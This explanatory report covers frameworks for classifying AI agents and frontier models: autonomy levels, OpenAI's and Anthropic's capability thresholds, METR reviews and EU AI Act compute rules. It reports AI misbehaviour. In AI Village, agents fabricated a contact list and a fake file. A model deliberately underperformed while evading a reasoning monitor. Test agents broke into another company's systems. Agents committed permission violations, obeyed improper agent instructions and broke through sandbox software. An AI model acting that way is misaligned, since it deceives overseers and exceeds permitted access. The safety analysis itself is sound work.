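An agent's level of autonomy doesn't show how much damage it could do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy and three other dimensions. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, taking into account how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity ranges from one simple aim to many subgoals the agent must balance. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can do.

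| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude can operate a browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest different safeguards for each dimension, such as closer monitoring for higher autonomy and stricter safety requirements for higher efficacy.

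Their efficacy rating combines the agent's impact, $i$, with its environment, $e$. Impact is 1 if constrained, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. The environment is 1 if simulated, 2 if the agent affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects. Their table of ratings is equivalent to

$$E = i + e - 1$$

An agent that can only observe scores 0. The formula gives a 3 both to an agent with complete control of a simulation and to a robot with a very limited set of movements, although only the robot could injure someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as rough guides that need refinement. The environment categories also don't cover some agents that use office software. For example, an agent that makes a bank transfer doesn't need a person to carry out its decision, but it doesn't handle physical objects.

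### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should always keep some control over AI agents. The Hugging Face researchers considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that more autonomy can make agents more useful but also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. They found no clear benefit in giving up control completely. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), published a few months later, takes the same position.

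One of the paper's examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control, but the people involved had a second source of information and a very strong reason to check it. Many approval requests don't meet these conditions. For example, a user who approves an agent's fiftieth command may have neither.

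Mitchell and colleagues also mean something different by "fully autonomous". Their own five levels depend on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, or decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". The office assistant writes and runs code, but only in a sandbox, so it is probably not fully autonomous by this definition. Without the sandbox it might be, even if an employee had to approve every email.

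Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that full autonomy is generally undesirable. They make an exception for a system with limited capabilities and reliably aligned behaviour, whose effects people can completely contain. Feng and colleagues also think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they would consider it in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

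Mitchell and colleagues discuss a more ambitious reply, that highly autonomous general AI could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that developers could pursue such systems while keeping some human control. This seems right as far as it goes, because most of the promised benefits don't depend on removing people's ability to shut the system down. Anthropic's results don't refute this position, because a company that replaces individual approvals with an automated check can still set the rules and stop the agent. But the results do suggest that keeping a person in the process isn't enough by itself.

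### When agents deal with other agents

An agent's level can also be misleading because Feng and colleagues' definition of a user allows that user to be another agent. An operator-level agent might therefore take all its instructions from an observer-level agent, with no person involved after the first request.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), classifies groups of agents by who governs them.

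| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Who can add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | A company's internal system for processing claims | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow shared rules | A marketplace where companies' agents trade | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared framework |
| Open environments | No central authority | Agents that meet on the public internet | Each organisation, plus collective action such as voluntary standards |

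Even when one organisation governs them all, agents that pass every test individually can fail as a group. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Rating each agent's autonomy would not have revealed this problem, which came from the shared files and the agents' trust in one another.

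Other failures defeat the controls that the levels depend on. An agent without permission to make a payment might persuade an authorised agent to make it. If someone switches off an agent that has started others, the others may keep running. People also struggle to supervise large groups of agents, because each agent adds more actions to review.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats autonomy levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high, and combines the level with scores on 12 other scales, such as data sensitivity and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. It gives a group of agents the highest risk rating of any member. This prevents a company from hiding one dangerous agent among several harmless ones, but it doesn't account for danger that comes from how the agents interact, as in AI Village.

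### The office assistant at two levels

Suppose the office assistant plans and carries out each task by itself. The employee can only read its log and switch it off, unless the company has turned on the approval setting, which also lets the employee approve or reject external emails. When the assistant settles the disputed invoice, the employee checks the reply before it goes to the supplier if the setting is on, and otherwise finds it in the log afterwards. The table shows how the schemes classify the assistant with the setting on and off.

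| Scheme | Approval on | Approval off |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | 3 | 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| Liu and colleagues | High risk | High risk |

Liu and colleagues' rating stays the same because a high score on any one scale makes an agent high risk, and nobody can reliably recall a sent email. Commercial products already have settings like this one. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but a business can let them run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues put agents running this way at level 5.

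How much the setting reduces risk depends on how many mistakes the employees catch. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the assistant's 10,400 external emails a year contains a harmful mistake, which makes about ten a year. If employees caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they would stop one or two. They might do better with emails, which are easier to understand than computer commands, but they might also do worse after approving hundreds of them.

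Asking for approval less often could help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of these rejections probably reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than safety concerns, but users seem to give plans more thought. The company could require approval only for emails that contain salary data, change a price or mention a new bank account. The assistant would still be at level 4, and employees would have far fewer messages to read.

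The company's agent would also stay at the same level if the supplier replaced its accounts clerk with an agent. But the company would no longer govern every agent involved, so the arrangement would move out of Reid and colleagues' singular tier. If the two agents then agreed on the wrong price and the employee approved it without reading it, the company would need the supplier's cooperation or a legal process to reverse the deal.

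## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic also classify models by the most severe harm they could enable, whatever their modalities, tools or level of autonomy. Each company sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A threshold for biological weapons, for example, depends on how much a model could help someone make them, whether that person types a question or uploads a photograph of a failed experiment.

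### OpenAI's categories in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and used it to rate models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), rearranges the categories and drops the low and medium ratings because they had no practical role in the company's work.

| Category in 2023 | Treatment since April 2025 |
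|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical: tracked. Nuclear and radiological: research category |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: tracked. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: research categories |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The harm must be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

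Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI made this a research category because the company did not yet understand well enough how the ability would lead to severe harm. Under this category, OpenAI must still report on its safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions) if a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category.

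A weakness of the criteria is that a danger can stay off the tracked list because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI commits to work on such dangers under its research categories, but these categories have no High or Critical thresholds.

### The High and Critical levels

A High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous. A Critical capability creates a new route with no precedent.

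| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
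| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

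These definitions are too broad to test directly, so OpenAI uses narrower tests and sets a score on each that suggests a model may have reached the level. The table shows its four tests for High biological capability, with GPT-6 Astra's results from the model's system card.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
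| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because a model may refuse questions it could answer. If a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and refuses $r$, OpenAI's upper estimate of its ability is $(c + r)/n$. The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra passed the threshold only because OpenAI counted all 16 refusals as correct. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but noted that two of the three tests it passed may have become too easy to be useful.

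Astra did not reach the High level for self-improvement. Writing code is only part of a research engineer's job, so a model can fall short of this level even though AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was below the company's threshold for that test.

Ratings like this also depend on the model doing its best. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to answer badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that it held back in its other tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that was holding back,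 which makes a rating below a threshold less certain than one above it.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), gave little detail. It cited expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days that showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

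By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The score was weak evidence, because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on this version, compared with 5.5% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

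The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but no hints. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running the browser. This took 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours against the official release. In a separate test on an operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the system.

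The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access.

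OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and its published examples cover one browser and one operating system, which could reasonably be said to fall short. But OpenAI also had unpublished details, and wrongly classifying Astra as Critical would mainly have caused delay and inconvenience, while failing to classify it as Critical if it was could have left a dangerous model poorly guarded.

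### What the Critical rating required

For a model with Critical cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The company slowed its work considerably but did not stop all of it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
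| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned training run, but continued smaller ones |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to an incident in which agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading lab delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns.

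Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level, the continued training is hard to reconcile with the required halt. If it applied on 1 September, OpenAI could say that the necessary safeguards were already in place. The framework didn't settle this or define a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was still promising a revision. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard after it had the model, and then itself decided that the model met the standard.

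OpenAI still had substantial safeguards. It encrypted copies of Astra, isolated the environments where the model ran and monitored it whenever it was used with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring training and testing took about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

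In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. This emphasises the period before release more than the High level does, since the High level requires safeguards against misuse only when outsiders get access.

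### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Removing a category can change what a company tests before release. When persuasion was still in the framework, OpenAI tested and rated how persuasive GPT-4o was in text and speech. Astra's ratings under the framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not persuasion.

OpenAI made the change because it judged that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, which cover only severe harms, and often needs solutions at the level of society. The company still bans using its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations.

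Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. To apply it, the company needs evidence of how much conversations with a model change what people think or do.

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, partly because the EU's Code of Practice includes it among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement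 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The legal document also sets a lower threshold for severe harm. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries.

OpenAI has a good argument for monitoring, because the damage from an influence campaign depends on how many accounts spread the messages and whom they reach, which a test of one conversation can't measure. But monitoring may miss messages that users copy to other sites, and it can't show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one until people are already using it. A company that wants to know this before release also needs to test the model.

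### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model and against misuse, mainly by people with modest resources who wanted chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

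In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. When it explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) counted this as a success because the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

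The thresholds proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

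OpenAI describes the same limitation in its governance framework. Failing some tests can rule out a capability, but passing them doesn't prove that the model has it. Easy tests of this kind work well while models are weak. Once models pass all of them, a company has to rely on slow experiments and expert judgement.

One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its safety case didn't depend only on that decision.

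### From levels to Risk Reports

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work, then assesses the overall risk.

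Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log of changes to the policy. Version 3.1, from April, clarified an AI research threshold, which referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the overall rate of progress. Productivity could double without doubling overall progress if researchers were short of computing power, so the choice could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

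Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August list updated thresholds for both these weapons and automated AI research.

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic weakened its commitments just as they were about to become demanding. The original policy required stronger safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. Version 3 allows the company to miss a goal on its roadmap as long as it reports this openly. Changing the thresholds as models approach them also makes it harder to hold the company to its earlier promises.

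Anthropic replies that it could not have met some of the higher requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argues that defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet would have defeated the purpose. It also publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so outsiders can check what changed.

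OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, one company's poor safeguards can lower the standard at another.

### METR's reviews

A Risk Report is more informative than a safety level, but it is a check on the company only if outsiders can test its argument. In the August report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. It claims, for example, that its models probably aren't very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

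Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not independently check its evidence.

Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and the researchers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later reviews.

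METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low. But it considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, so the ambiguity that Anthropic had described in February remained despite METR's better access.

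### Does a threshold apply to the model or the system?

OpenAI's thresholds apply to a model together with the best tools its testers can give it. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. The definition of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model". OpenAI must also test a new agent if it greatly extends what AI can do, and must reassess an existing model after a major change, such as releasing its parameters.

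Safeguards are part of the product, and the same model can be offered with different ones. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing a working attack to demonstrate a flaw. It completed 92% through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved security specialists. The model is rated Critical in both cases, although most users get a product that does very little of this work.

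A new scaffold can still bring problems that the model's rating doesn't reveal. In September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers. The company tested them separately for risks from long, unsupervised work. In one test, a dot did a series of related tasks with different permissions. Increasing the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten raised the share of runs with moderate permission violations from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

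Suppose the office assistant runs on Astra. The table shows how three changes would affect both OpenAI's cyber rating for Astra and the risk of everyday harm, such as a leaked salary or a wrong payment.

| Change to the assistant | Cyber rating of its model | Risk of everyday harm |
|---|---|---|
| The company connects it to the bank account | Still Critical | Higher |
| Employees must approve external emails | Still Critical | Lower, if they read them |
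| The company replaces Astra with GPT-6 Sol | Falls to High | Possibly higher |

As the last row shows, a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. OpenAI tested whether models would follow improper instructions from other agents on a message board, such as requests for private information. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol took an unauthorised action 11% of the time and Astra never did.

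The Critical rating also affects the company because OpenAI's monitoring can mistakenly stop a long task, even one unrelated to security. If the company connects to Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends there, and the assistant might leave an invoice half processed.

The rating should also affect how much the company trusts its sandbox. OpenAI asked Astra to break through 22 pieces of software similar to those that help isolate and filter programs in OpenAI's own systems. Astra broke through ten of them, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test to find weak points and has further layers of protection behind such software. An office assistant's sandbox may have fewer layers, so a company that switches to Astra should test the sandbox again, even if the assistant's tools and permissions stay the same.

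## The EU AI Act: general-purpose models and agents

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own capability thresholds and can revise them, whereas the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts categories into law. The Act classifies models mainly by how much computation was used to train them, and systems mainly by what their makers intend them for. Connecting a tool such as a mailbox doesn't directly change either classification, but tools can still matter under other parts of the rules.

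### Models and systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as text or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Both a plain chatbot and the office assistant fit this definition. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. This second definition excludes models that developers use only for research before release.

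The Act doesn't define the term "AI model" on its own. *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, gives the clearest distinction between models and systems. It says that models are essential components of systems, but become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

The EU AI Act sorts systems into risk tiers by intended use, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The Act also divides duties among three roles.

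| Role | Who has it for the office assistant | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer of the underlying model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| System provider | Whoever builds the assistant and offers it under their own name | Depend mostly on the intended use |
| Deployer | The company whose employees use it | Depend mostly on whether the assistant counts as high-risk |

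One company can have several roles. A developer that builds its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

### The test for a general-purpose model

The legal definition doesn't specify how general a model has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a test that is easier to apply. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate text (including computer code), speech, or images or video from text, and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

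An earlier draft had a threshold of $10^{22}$ and no condition about outputs, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so they can do a wider range of tasks than models that produce only images or video.

Image input does not affect whether a model meets this test. A chatbot that can read scanned invoices meets the second condition because it writes text, and would do so even if it couldn't read images. The image classifier that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained takes in pictures but returns only a label, so it would not meet the test however much compute was used to train it.

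Actions aren't on the list of outputs either. This makes little difference for a computer-use agent, whose model writes its clicks and commands as text. But a model that controlled a robot by outputting only joint movements would fail the test, even if it could do hundreds of household tasks.

The Commission could still treat such a model as general-purpose, because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. In one of their examples, a model passes the test because it took $10^{24}$ operations to train and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The same applies to a model that only generates music with sung lyrics.

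### Counting training compute

For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute $C$ from the number of parameters $P$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold when

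$$D = \frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^9} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines apply the formula to several real models without naming them. The table shows three of these.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above $10^{23}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |
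| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes |

Under another of the Act's recitals, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Model A has nearly four billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens, but it falls below the Commission's threshold. Model C is above the threshold, although it has less than a sixth as many parameters as Model A.

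A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% use, this comes to

$$200{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (3 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23}$$

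Training on images adds to the total because the network processes image patches as tokens, but the effect can be small. A billion images of 196 patches each make about 0.2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1% of the 17 trillion in the example above. This excludes the computation for the image encoder.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, which is 100 times the first threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass $10^{25}$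 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it. Because they plan large training runs in advance, they may have to give notice before training starts. A developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards as grounds for exemption. OpenAI similarly rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity even in products that refuse most dangerous requests.

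The European Commission's *Recital 111* page says the count includes computation for the main training, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The guidelines exclude computation for testing a model and for failed experiments. They also exclude the original training of a "parent" model used in distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A small model distilled from a leading one could therefore come close to its abilities on some tasks with far less reported compute.

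The estimate also only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report $8 \times 10^{24}$ in good faith when the true figure was $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. The European Commission acknowledges that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but prefers it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

### Why adding tools leaves the count unchanged

Connecting a model to a mailbox does not change its parameters or the tokens it was trained on, so $6PD$ stays the same. Neither a better scaffold nor longer reasoning before an answer changes the count. If the developer trains the model to use a mailbox, however, that training is included.

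This could matter for models near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that techniques such as tools and scaffolds can improve performance on a benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. With such a technique, a model trained with $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations would perform on that benchmark as if it had been trained with $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. Its actual training compute would still be well below the legal threshold, unless the technique required a lot of extra training.

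A company that adds tools to a general-purpose model doesn't thereby become a model provider. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model trained with $10^{25}$. Connecting a mailbox uses no training compute, and training an adapter typically uses a tiny fraction of the original amount.

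The rule spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they didn't make, but it leaves responsibility for the model with a developer who may never have seen the scaffold. This is reasonable for changes in tone or formatting. It works less well when the scaffold makes the model good at hacking, as in Booz Allen's tests.

### Designation: another route for tools and modalities

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven groups of criteria for this decision. They include the model's input and output modalities, so image input can matter even though it is not part of the first test. The annex also mentions specific types of data, such as biological sequences, so the Commission could consider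 designating a fairly small model that designs proteins because of what it produces.

Another group of criteria covers test results, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Reach is also a criterion. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

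It isn't clear how to apply the criterion about tools, because tools usually belong to the system rather than the model. One company might give a model a calculator, and another might give the same model its bank login. The Commission could consider only the tools that the developer supplies, but it would then miss agents that other companies build. If it also considered the tools those companies add, a developer might acquire new duties because of what its customers did.

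Designation is also slower than the compute threshold. A model that passes $10^{25}$ operations enters the category immediately, but a designated model enters it only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. Before that, someone has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, and by then it may already be part of many products. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

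California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but connecting a tool does not increase it. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

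SB 53 has no equivalent of Annex XIII, so officials can't use a smaller model's tools as grounds for designating it. The law addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. This covers a frontier model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

### What the Code of Practice adds

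The EU's Code of Practice gives tools a larger role than the compute thresholds do. Independent experts, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among the chairs, wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies only to developers of models with systemic risk who choose to sign it. They must always assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
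- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

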